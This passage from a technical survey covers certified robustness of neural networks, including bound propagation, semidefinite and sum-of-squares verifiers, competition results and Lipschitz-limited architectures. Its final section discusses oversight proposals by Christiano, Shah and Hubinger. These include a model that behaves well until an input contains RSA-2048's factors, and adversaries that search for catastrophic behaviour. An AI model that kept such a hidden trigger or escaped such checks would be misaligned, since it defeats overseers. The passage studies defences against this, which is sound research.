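In the two-neuron example, with z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and the margin 2.2 − z₁ − z₂, the linear bound is −0.8, although the true minimum is 0.2. Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting on a neuron. If z₁ is off, the margin is 2.2 − z₂, which is at least 0.2 because z₂ is at most 2. If z₁ is on, the bound is still −0.8, so the verifier also splits on z₂. The sum z₁ + z₂ is then 2x₁ if both neurons are on and x₁ + x₂ if only z₁ is on. Neither exceeds 2, so the margin is at least 0.2 in all three cases, which proves robustness and gives the exact minimum.

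A split also adds information about the input, since y ≥ 0 holds throughout the "on" case. β-CROWN uses this constraint by subtracting βy from the margin for some β ≥ 0. This cannot raise the margin in that case, so a lower bound on the difference is also a lower bound on the margin. Gradient ascent can choose β together with α. Once the splits have fixed every undecided neuron, the network is linear and the best β gives the exact minimum, so the method is complete. For networks with few inputs, verifiers often halve the range of an input instead of splitting a neuron.

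The number of cases can double with every split. Branch and bound therefore brings back the long list of cases that sum-of-squares proofs are meant to avoid, although a good bound often closes a branch early. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shortens the list by tightening the limits on hidden neurons inside each branch. Verifiers usually leave these limits at their initial values because recomputing them is slow. In one example, a full recomputation takes 10 seconds per case.

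Their faster method uses linear inequalities that bound propagation has already produced. For example, if two inputs each lie between −1 and 1 and a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then neither input can be negative, so the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. Updating the limits over the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10. A second version improves a neuron's limit directly. For each inequality, it finds the best value of a single multiplier by sorting the points where the slope of the bound changes. On a graphics processor, one round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver that stopped after ten iterations.

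On a set of control problems, this second version cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million. On a benchmark of networks for database and video-streaming software, it halved the number of cases but increased the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Even with the new method, the verifier needed 1.1 billion cases and 22 hours to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. Without the method, it had not finished after three days.

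### The limit for one neuron at a time

Better choices of α cannot remove all the looseness. According to *SDP-CROWN*, Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for box-shaped input sets, the bounds of this family are essentially the best possible for methods that relax each neuron separately. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so for given limits on the neurons, no such method can be tighter than a linear program that contains every neuron's triangle. Bound propagation quickly approximates the value of that program.

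A test on a small digit-recognition network shows how much the limit can matter. The attacker could make changes of Euclidean length 1, and an attack left 54% of the images correctly classified. The linear program verified 9% of the images, and the semidefinite program of Chiu and Zhang verified 53%. Both used the tightest bounds on the hidden neurons that linear programming could supply. Everything else was equal too, so the difference comes from the relaxation.

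A multi-neuron relaxation gets past the barrier by describing several neurons jointly. In the two-neuron example, the triangles give z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, but the two neurons together satisfy

z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

The joint inequality holds because z₁ + z₂ − x₁ is a convex function of the inputs, so its maximum lies at a corner of the square, and it equals 1 at all four corners. The inequality lowers the bound from 3 to 2, which is exact. Such inequalities are hard to find because k neurons have up to 2^k on/off patterns. In their survey, Li and colleagues rank multi-neuron relaxations as tighter than semidefinite ones, and semidefinite ones as tighter than linear programming, but they note that the computation multi-neuron relaxations require can grow exponentially with the number of neurons unless the user caps the number of linear constraints. The ranking is only a rough guide, since the degree-2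 program can be looser than the triangle relaxation for a single neuron.

Cutting planes are extra inequalities of this kind that a verifier adds during the search. GCP-CROWN takes them from an integer programming solver, while BICCOS derives them from branch and bound itself. If the verifier has proved that no attack can make neuron a on while neuron b is off, it can add u_a ≤ u_b for the rest of the search, where u is 1 when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect at ε = 0.3 on a convolutional digit classifier trained against attacks. Verified accuracy, which could be at most 76.5%, was 71.0% with β-CROWN, 71.5% with GCP-CROWN and 76.0% with BICCOS.

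### Cheap bounds and many splits

When each pixel has its own limit, this combination beats the semidefinite solvers on their own test networks. On the photograph network with 20,000 neurons, Dathathri and colleagues certified 32.8% of the images, taking up to three hours for each. Zhou and colleagues report 47.0% for β-CROWN and 51.5% with cutting planes and their own method added, in about 8 seconds per verified image. The samples of images probably differ a little, but not enough to explain the gap. The network still classified 65% of the images correctly under attack, so some looseness remains here too.

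The annual competition shows the same pattern on a wider range of problems. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. In both years the best tools combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. No semidefinite method appears in any of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 report.

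A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or attack and loses 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which includes most of the methods above, won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 attacks. The organisers counted one of its answers as incorrect.

The SuperSimple entry does no splitting. It tries an attack, then α-CROWN, and gives up if both fail. It produced 544 proofs, a little over a quarter of the winner's total. Splitting explains only part of the difference, because SuperSimple scored on fewer benchmarks and the designers of some benchmarks had removed every image that plain bound propagation could verify.

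The competition's format puts pure semidefinite solvers at a disadvantage, though. Several image benchmarks allow only 100 seconds per problem, which is too short for these solvers. Most problems also give each input its own range, whereas the solvers do best under threat models that limit the total change. The competition also does not yet require tools to produce a checkable proof, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal. Such a requirement would favor sum-of-squares certificates, because checking one means testing a single matrix, whereas a branch-and-bound proof must account for every case.

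### A ball inside a box

Limits on the total change also matter for inputs other than pixels. A generative network can turn a short code into a picture, and a small change in the code may alter the lighting or the pose. Researchers usually measure such changes by their Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm.

Linear bound propagation handles this threat model poorly. Its lines for the ReLU must hold over a range for each neuron separately, so it encloses the ball of allowed inputs in a box. For a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions, the box extends ρ in every direction, and its corners lie √n · ρ from the centre. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, so the corners are about 55 times farther from the centre than any allowed input. An attacker limited to a perturbation of length 8/255, or about 0.03, can change a single value by that much or all the values by about 0.0006 each, but the box allows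 all of them to change by 0.03 at once.

SDP-CROWN keeps the usual backward pass but replaces the constant term of its linear bounds. For one layer of ReLUs, let x now be the list of the neurons' inputs, which lies within ρ of a centre x̂. Let c contain the neurons' coefficients in the margin and g the slopes of the linear bound. The task is to find the largest h for which

c · ReLU(x) ≥ g · x + h

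holds throughout the ball. With the usual split into positive and negative parts, xᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, each neuron has a small moment matrix with rows for 1, uᵢ and vᵢ, and only the ball constraint links these matrices. In the dual of this semidefinite program, every multiplier except one has a simple best value. What remains is the multiplier λ > 0 of the ball:

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + (φ₁² + … + φₙ²)/λ], where φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0}.

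The formula is easy to check. Subtract the ball constraint ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖² ≥ 0, multiplied by λ/2, from c · ReLU(x) − g · x. Since either uᵢ or vᵢ is zero, the remainder contains one of two expressions for each neuron:

(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ)uᵢ + λuᵢ²/2  or  (gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ)vᵢ + λvᵢ²/2.

Completing the square shows that neither can fall below −φᵢ²/(2λ). Summing these lower bounds over i and adding the constant −λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²)/2 gives h. Any positive λ yields a valid bound, so gradient ascent can tune λ along with α. For a layer of n neurons, a full semidefinite program has about n² unknowns, whereas this method adds one.

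For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives the exact constant for the chosen slopes. For −max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0) on the disc of radius 1, bound propagation uses the slopes −½ and −½ and, because of the box, the constant −1, which gives a lower bound of −1.707. The new constant is −0.707, which raises the bound to −1.414, the true minimum. With n such neurons, the constant improves from −n/2 to −√n/2, so its magnitude shrinks by the full factor of √n.

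### The test with 65,000 neurons

*SDP-CROWN* compares the method with other methods on 200 test images per network. The largest network, which classifies colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, has six convolutional and three fully connected layers, 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. The attacker's change to an image could have a length of at most 8/255 on this network and 1 on the small digit network. The Lipschitz bound in the table is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change.

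| Method | Small digit network | Photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| Withstood the attack | 54% | 72.5% |
| Full semidefinite program | 53% in 0.3 h | too slow |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% in 2.5 s | 63.5% in 73 s |
| Simple Lipschitz bound | 29% in 0.02 s | 47.5% in 1.2 s |
| BICCOS | 38% in 198 s | 6.0% in 282 s |
| β-CROWN | 36% in 302 s | 5.0% in 289 s |
| α-CROWN | 1.5% in 1.2 s | 2.5% in 47 s |

On the photograph network, splitting and cutting planes barely help, because the box leaves too many neurons undecided. Even the Lipschitz bound, which multiplies nine numbers, does far better than branch and bound. But this test favours both the Lipschitz bound and SDP-CROWN, because the researchers had retrained all the networks to keep the layers' stretching factors small. The Lipschitz bound is computed from these factors, and SDP-CROWN uses them to carry the ball from layer to layer. On the small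 digit network, SDP-CROWN also falls well short of the full semidefinite program and of branch and bound, so it is faster but loses a good part of the tightness.

### Keeping the tilt of the ellipsoid

The retraining hides a weakness in SDP-CROWN that *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in another ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Suppose two neurons receive y₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂, with (x₁, x₂) in the disc of radius 1. Their inputs never differ by more than 0.2. The smallest axis-parallel ellipse that the method can use is a circle of radius √2, which contains the point y₁ = 1, y₂ = −1, where the inputs differ by 2. The enclosure therefore loses most of the dependence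 between the two neurons, which was the reason for using a semidefinite bound.

The new method keeps the condition that y = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's set, and it chooses the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. Keeping the weight matrix brings back a large matrix that must be positive semidefinite. The method instead requires that, after a suitable rescaling, each diagonal entry of this matrix be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every such matrix corresponds to a sum of squares with at most two terms inside each square. This condition is stronger than positive semidefiniteness, so it rules out some proofs, but it is easier to check, and a graphics processor can do so row by row.

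The bounds also fit into branch and bound. Chiu and colleagues gave each image up to 150 seconds in the versions that split. The table shows verified accuracy:

| Network | Withstood the attack | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | New bound | New bound with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 65,000 neurons, retrained | 72.5% | 6% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 98% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
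| Digits, attack-trained | 98.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| Photographs, attack-trained | 63.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

The last three networks were not trained to limit their stretching factors, and the simple Lipschitz bound verified nothing on them. On the attack-trained photograph network, the original SDP-CROWN does worse than BICCOS, while the new bound beats both even without splitting. So the best results for total-change attacks now come from combining semidefinite reasoning inside a bound-propagation tool with branch and bound. On the 65,000-neuron network, this combination takes 14 seconds per image and leaves a gap of only 2 percentage points between the share of images that withstand attack and the share it certifies.

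### The largest networks

Each approach now reaches a different size of network:

| Approach | Largest networks | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Degree-2 semidefinite program | about 20,000 neurons | fully connected, convolutional |
| SDP-CROWN and its successor | 65,000 neurons, 2.47 million parameters | fully connected, convolutional |
| Linear bounds with branch and bound | 138 million parameters | also residual networks, object detectors and small vision transformers |

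VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for VGG16, some of which let the attacker change only a single pixel. The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty, because a verifier has to split only on undecided neurons. α,β-CROWN also settled 20 of 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs could vary.

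Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are much harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input and then apply exponentials, so each step needs new linear bounds, which are looser than the two lines around a ReLU. The competition's two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 1/255, α,β-CROWN verified 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as safe, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed the images with known attacks. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

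None of the papers that introduced the semidefinite verifiers in the table report results on transformers. A transformer's products of two variables fit naturally into a degree-2 program, but its exponentials would need polynomial enclosures like those for the sigmoid and tanh. Large language models have more than a million times as many parameters as the competition's transformers.

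## Can a network be trained to be easier to certify?

The verifiers compared so far take a finished network and look for a proof. A designer who can still choose the weights can instead train a network so that a weak proof requiring little computation is enough to certify it. *SDP-CROWN* reports results for a small convolutional digit classifier retrained to limit how far each layer can stretch a change in its input. For changes of Euclidean length 0.3, 84.5% of the images withstood an attack. Multiplying the layers' stretching factors took a tenth of a second and certified 77.5%, while α-CROWN certified none. Such training may reduce accuracy, because the same weights have to fit the data and keep the proof short.

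### The gradient certificate of January 2018

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks with one hidden layer this way, before they developed their program for deeper networks. Their certificate limits the slope of the margin. Like the later Lipschitz program of Chen and colleagues, it uses a switch sⱼ for each neuron and a variable tᵢ between −1 and 1 for each pixel. If every pixel may move by ε, the margin c₀ + c₁z₁ + … + cₘzₘ falls by at most ε times the maximum of

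Σ tᵢWⱼᵢcⱼsⱼ over all pixels i and neurons j, with each sⱼ between 0 and 1.

This problem resembles Max-Cut and is just as hard to solve exactly. The degree-2 relaxation rescales the switches to run from −1 to 1 and replaces the products with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix P. For images of digits and a network with 500 neurons, P has 1,285 rows, and no diagonal entry may exceed 1.

This program does not depend on the image, so one solution per pair of digits, 45 in all, covers every image. Solving all 45 programs for a trained network took about eight hours. After that, certifying an image only requires running the network and subtracting.

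Eight hours is still far too long for a step that training repeats thousands of times, so Raghunathan and colleagues used the dual. Let M be the matrix of the objective, let D = 1,285, and pick any numbers a₁, …, a_D. The sum of MₖₗPₖₗ over all k and l is at most

D · λ⁺(M − diag(a)) + max(a₁, 0) + … + max(a_D, 0),

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Every choice of a gives a valid bound, as with the multipliers that Dathathri and colleagues later searched for. Gradient descent can therefore adjust a and the network's weights together, with the bound added to the usual classification loss. The derivative needs only the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, and each step handled nine pairs of classes instead of all 45. When training ended, the current values of a gave almost as good a certificate as solving the programs in full.

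An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training against it can settle on weights for which that attack fails but a better one would succeed. Training with a certificate guards against this because the certificate gives an upper bound. When that bound is loose, it overstates the loss, so training tends to move away from those weights.

The resulting network misclassified 4.2% of unchanged MNIST images, and its certificate guaranteed that no attack at ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. A projected gradient descent attack raised it to about 15%. Networks trained with two simpler penalties on the size of the weights did worse, with attacks succeeding on more than 35% of the images. Most of the gap between 15% and 35% came from looseness in the certificate, because the later program of Raghunathan and colleagues left only 20% of the images uncertified on the same network.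 However, training for the certificate made the network somewhat less robust than training against attacks, which gave a network of the same shape an error of only 11% under attack.

### Why the certificate did not transfer

As noted earlier, the gradient certificate failed on 93% of the images when applied to a network that Kolter and Wong had trained for a linear relaxation. One source of looseness is that the bound allows every combination of switches, including those that no allowed input produces. Take a single input x between −0.2 and 0.2 and the margin

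11 + 10 max(x + 2, 0) − 10 max(x + 3, 0).

Both neurons are always on, so the margin is always 1. The gradient certificate also covers the case where the first neuron is on and the second is off. The slope is then 10, and the bound drops to 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. A linear relaxation is exact here because neither neuron can switch.

This probably explains much of the failure, because most neurons in Kolter and Wong's network could not switch between active and inactive on a typical image, but the gradient certificate treats all of them as undecided.

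The linear approach extended more easily to deeper networks. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a convolutional digit classifier with a provable error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1. Wong, in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, lowered this to 3.1% and reached a provable error of 36.4% on small colour photographs at ε = 2/255. More recent work often separates training from the final proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, trains a seven-layer convolutional network with the help of a teacher network, then certifies it with α,β-CROWN. The network from January 2018 is now used mainly to test new verifiers, such as that of Maleki and colleagues.

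### A limit on the slope, built in

A designer can use layers whose Lipschitz constants cannot exceed a known limit, instead of penalising a steep slope. The limits of successive layers multiply, so a stack of layers limited to 1 is also limited to 1, whatever weights training produces. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of such designs.

The certificate takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the list of all class scores has constant L in Euclidean distance and the attacker's change has length r. The list of scores then moves by at most Lr. The margin is the difference of two scores, and a difference of two entries can change by at most √2 times the distance the list moves. The margin therefore stays positive as long as

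r < margin/(√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the certified radius is 0.3/1.414, or about 0.21. That covers a change of length 36/255 ≈ 0.14, a common test in this literature, but not one of length 72/255 ≈ 0.28, which requires a margin of 0.4.

A large margin certifies only a small radius unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is also small. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, around one photograph, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same photograph, a Lipschitz-limited network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 when L = 1. A small constant is not enough either, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins gets correct but useless certificates. The training loss for Lipschitz-limited networks therefore penalises margins below √2 · Lε, where ε is the radius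 the designer wants to certify.

On the smallest digit-recognition network in *SDP-CROWN*, estimating the constant with a semidefinite program instead of by multiplying the layers' factors raised verified accuracy only from 29% to 30.5%.

### A layer with a sum-of-squares proof inside

The obvious way to build a layer with Lipschitz constant 1 is to divide its weight matrix by its largest stretching factor. With ReLUs, this can make the network's slope smaller than it needs to be. The function |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) has constant 1, but the two weight matrices that compute it each have a stretching factor of √2, and the product of these factors is 2. Dividing each matrix by its factor makes the network output |x|/2, which halves the margin.

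The SLL layer (for SDP-based Lipschitz layer), which Alexandre Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this loss. It computes

x − 2WT⁻¹ max(Wᵀx + b, 0),

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries for which T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite. With one input, W = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer outputs x − 2 max(x, 0) = −|x|, at full slope.

To see that the constant is 1, take two inputs that differ by d. Let uᵢ be the difference between the two inputs of neuron i, so that u = Wᵀd, and let sᵢ be the difference between its two outputs. The slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so sᵢ(uᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0. Expanding the squares gives

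‖d‖² − ‖d − 2WT⁻¹s‖² = 4 Σ sᵢ(uᵢ − sᵢ)/Tᵢ + 4(T⁻¹s)ᵀ(T − WᵀW)(T⁻¹s).

The first term on the right adds up positive multiples of known inequalities, and the second is a sum of squares because its matrix is positive semidefinite. The two outputs are therefore never farther apart than the two inputs. This degree-2 sum-of-squares proof holds for every input and every W, so nobody has to run a solver to find it.

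The layer computes T from a formula. In Brau and colleagues' version, Tᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. T − WᵀW is then positive semidefinite because it passes the row-by-row test that Chiu and colleagues use in their bounds for finished networks.

Other designs have to estimate the stretching factor, usually with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but more images had adversarial examples within that distance than were left uncertified, so some of its certificates were false.

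### Sum-of-squares layers

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning*, place the semidefinite program inside a learning system. A neural network outputs the coefficients of a polynomial, and a layer then solves a sparse sum-of-squares program to get a proven bound, such as a lower bound on the polynomial's minimum. The training loss uses this bound.

Computing the gradient takes little extra work once the program is solved. The program minimises a linear function of pseudo-expectations, so the derivative of the optimum with respect to a monomial's coefficient is that monomial's pseudo-expectation. In Chen's example on the disc, the minimum of c · x₁x₂ is −c/2 for positive c, and its derivative, −½, equals Ẽ[x₁x₂] at the optimum. The layer reads these values from the small overlapping moment matrices that the solver has already computed.

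The layer guarantees the bound it returns, up to the solver's tolerance, but that bound is only as tight as the chosen relaxation allows. The layer does not guarantee how the network that produced the coefficients would respond to a changed input.

Gursoy and Mansard tested the layer on polynomial bounds, binary optimisation, robot shapes, coupled oscillators, the recovery of orientations from noisy measurements, pendulum control and a design task. On a binary problem with 384 variables, it used 1.7 gibibytes of memory, while a version without sparsity used 164 gibibytes, and one forward and backward pass took less than half a second. The layer was up to 2.65 times faster than a general method for differentiating the same sparse program.

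In the design task, a network had to propose designs whose certified bound beat a reference value by at least 0.005:

| Training signal | Designs that missed the requirement | Programs solved in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from the layer | 0 of 160 | 480 |
| Gradient estimated by solving again | 14 of 160 | 3,360 |
| Loss on sampled points | 30 of 160 | 0 |
| Layer present, gradient blocked | 160 of 160 | 480 |

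The 160 designs come from only five training runs, and the sampled loss succeeded completely in three of them. The benefit was also small for pendulum control. Controllers trained on sampled points were all certified too, with slightly lower margins. For two or three coupled pendulums, controllers trained without any certificate were also certified.

The tasks do not include classifier robustness, and the usual verification program would not fit the optimization layer, which keeps its constraints fixed and lets training change only the objective. In the usual program, a hidden layer's weights appear in the ReLU constraint z(z − y) = 0 through y = Wx + b. The gradient program of January 2018 has the right form, since its weights appear only in the objective. But that objective multiplies every pixel's variable by every neuron's, so the program has little sparsity to exploit.

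### What does the certificate cost in accuracy?

In principle, limiting the slope need not reduce accuracy. A two-class classifier can use as its score the distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has Lipschitz constant 1, leads to the same decisions and certifies exactly the true radius. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that ReLU networks whose layers add their input back, as SLL does, can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set. The question is still open for functions with several outputs.

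In practice there is a cost, though it has shrunk. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare their own design with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt uses weight matrices that preserve lengths exactly, and it combines neighbouring parts of the image by shifting them. AOL is a linear layer that uses the same row sums as SLL. The last three columns give verified accuracy for changes of the stated length:

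| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| SLL, extra generated images | 83 million | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

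Ordinary networks reach about 99% on this dataset, so the best certified network is roughly six points less accurate. A shortage of data seems to account for much of the loss. SLL was 12 points more accurate when trained with generated images and about a third of the parameters, although the training recipe also differed. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its accuracy but lowered its verified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the training set adds about 5% to verified accuracy.

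The loss of accuracy is much larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and where the best ordinary networks reach about 90%. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy, with 41.2% verified at radius 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture for a radius of 1, which is about seven times larger, accuracy fell to 41.0% and verified accuracy to 22.4%. Larger networks recover some of the lost accuracy. On 400 of the classes, quadrupling the width raised verified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The objection about capacity is therefore right in the sense that a certifiable network needs far more parameters to reach the same accuracy.

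Networks trained only against attacks also lose accuracy, so not all of the loss is due to the certificate. However, they appear to withstand much larger changes. The best one that Brau and colleagues cite for CIFAR-10 withstands attacks on 74% of the images when every colour value may change by up to 8/255. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table. Lipschitz-based methods are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" among those that give a guarantee at this per-value limit, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

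Limiting the slope also restricts the choice of architecture. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the slope of their products can grow without limit, as the slope of x² does. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

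## Can the idea work without a formal specification?

The certificates described so far all prove a statement that someone can write as a formula: for every input within ε of this image, the correct class has the highest score. There is no such formula for "never act catastrophically". A well-informed person might still recognise a catastrophe when shown one, and Christiano asks in a 2018 post whether that ability is enough for verification.

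Christiano assumes an overseer more capable than the model, who can judge from an input and the model's output whether the output is catastrophically bad. He is mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to the wrong goal, rather than odd behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. He suggests three ways to work without a handwritten specification.

One approach is to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. This model is needed only during verification, so it can be slow. Another approach is amplification, which builds a stronger overseer out of many calls to a weaker, trusted one. Both produce a formal specification, because a trained checker is itself a formula, though a very long one. A verifier could combine the checker and the network being verified into a single network, then prove that the checker never flags a catastrophe. The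 proof would not cover catastrophes that the checker fails to recognise.

The third proposal, which Christiano calls "verification" without specification, has four steps:

1. Take an external checker that recognises catastrophes in concrete cases.
2. Choose a proof system. This determines the adversary's enlarged set of attacks, which for sum-of-squares proofs are the pseudodistributions.
3. Extend the checker so that it can judge these attacks too.
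4. Train an adversary to find an attack that the extended checker flags.

### Judging an attack that does not exist

If the checker were a polynomial c, positive for safe behaviour and negative for catastrophes, step 3 would be automatic. We could evaluate c on a pseudodistribution by computing Ẽ[c], as we do for the margin, and a positive lower bound on Ẽ[c] would prove safety. But an external checker can only judge concrete cases, and a pseudodistribution may not correspond to any. In the example of three signs with correlations of −½, no actual distribution over signs has those correlations, so there are no samples to show the overseer.

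Someone would therefore have to define the checker's verdict on a table of averages. The definition must agree with the original checker on every real input, or the adversary could miss a real attack. It must also classify fictitious attacks on safe models as harmless, because training could not remove a false alarm that every safe model triggers.

Duality also restricts how the verdict can depend on the averages. If the verdict is a linear function of them, it equals Ẽ[c] for some polynomial c, so defining it amounts to writing a specification. A convex safety score would also work, because linear functions can bound it from below. If the verdict comes from an arbitrary neural network that reads the moment matrix, the search is no longer a semidefinite program. The adversary can then get stuck, so its failure to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

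One could try to learn c from the checker's verdicts. For images of 784 pixels that are each black or white, a quadratic polynomial has 307,721 coefficients, so fitting it takes at least that many graded verdicts. If the checker is quadratic, the fit is correct on all 2^784 images. Otherwise the fit will be wrong on some images outside the sample, and the sum-of-squares certificate will be a valid proof about the wrong polynomial. Further sampling could show that the fit is usually right on images drawn from some distribution, but not that it is right on the image an adversary would choose.

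This is one way to understand Christiano's remark that the dual would have "a subtle statistical interpretation" instead of being a traditional certificate. He did not work out this interpretation, and no published experiment appears to have tried the proposal with pseudodistributions.

### Shah's objections and Christiano's replies

When the post reappeared on the Alignment Forum in January 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments. The same objections appear almost word for word in Shah (2019), *Alignment Newsletter #43*.

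Shah considers the missing specification a deal-breaker unless verification is combined with other methods. Christiano anticipated this objection in his essay, conceding that the problem looks unfixable at first sight and that none of the three proposals is satisfactory alone, but he hoped that partial solutions could be combined. Shah could see some uses for a catastrophe checker but did not understand the specific method Christiano had in mind. That is a fair complaint, since the essay does not define step 3.

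Another objection was that most verification techniques assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting an overseer takes substantial resources. Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should take only somewhat more compute. Shah answered that worst-case guarantees need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio gets worse in complex environments. Christiano doubted that this holds in general, because verification may add little compute if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes up most of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the added compute was not a clear obstruction.

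Christiano's reply is most convincing when the checker is a network of about the same size as the model, and less so when the checkers are human overseers. At one minute per verdict, the 307,721 verdicts needed for even a quadratic fit on black-and-white images would take about 5,100 hours. Sum-of-squares proofs normally need no verdicts because they use the specification's algebra, which an external checker doesn't provide.

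Shah also pointed out that someone with limited access to the specification has to extrapolate it to all possible inputs. Christiano's replies in the comments do not address this. The relaxed checker makes the task harder because it also has to extrapolate to inputs that do not exist.

### Pseudo-inputs

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops a related idea of Christiano's. Some dangerous inputs are impossible to produce during training. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number published as a factoring challenge. An adversary who cannot factor the number cannot trigger the failure, but someone may publish the factors after the model is in use.

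The adversary therefore only has to describe the situation. Such a description is a pseudo-input, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano sets two conditions for the permitted pseudo-inputs:

- It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

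The first condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which would create a test that no model could pass. "Acceptable" is a weak standard here because honest mistakes and useless answers both meet it.

In the basic version, an amplified copy of the model names the pseudo-input on which the model is most likely to misbehave, then judges whether it would. The model receives a penalty if the answer is yes. Hubinger prefers to weight each pseudo-input α by how likely it is to come up in use:

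penalty = P(α) · P(unacceptable behaviour | α).

If one input in a million fits the description and the model misbehaves on half of those, the penalty is 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is the probability that an input fits the description and the model misbehaves on it, so even with exact probabilities it is only a lower bound on the total risk. In this respect the penalty resembles an attack more than a certificate. The description "any input at all" would give the total risk, but then the adversary would contribute nothing and the result would depend entirely on the probability estimate.

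Hubinger's post analyses the scheme without testing it. Hubinger concludes that success depends mainly on transparency tools, which help people understand what happens inside a model. The scheme needs a capable model that is not too hard to find and that the overseer can confirm is safe. The overseer, which is built from the model it oversees, must also not share that model's faults. Later researchers have tested a narrower relaxation, latent adversarial training, in which the adversary changes the model's hidden activations directly. This avoids having to describe situations in words.

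### Pseudo-inputs and pseudodistributions compared

Christiano's two conditions describe a trade-off that every relaxation faces, between ease of search and false alarms. Pseudodistributions have an exact definition and can be searched efficiently at any fixed degree, and if the search fails, the dual gives a proof. This requires the model and the specification to be written as polynomial constraints. Pseudo-inputs can describe almost anything, but nobody has defined which ones to allow, no search method has a guarantee, and a failed search proves nothing.

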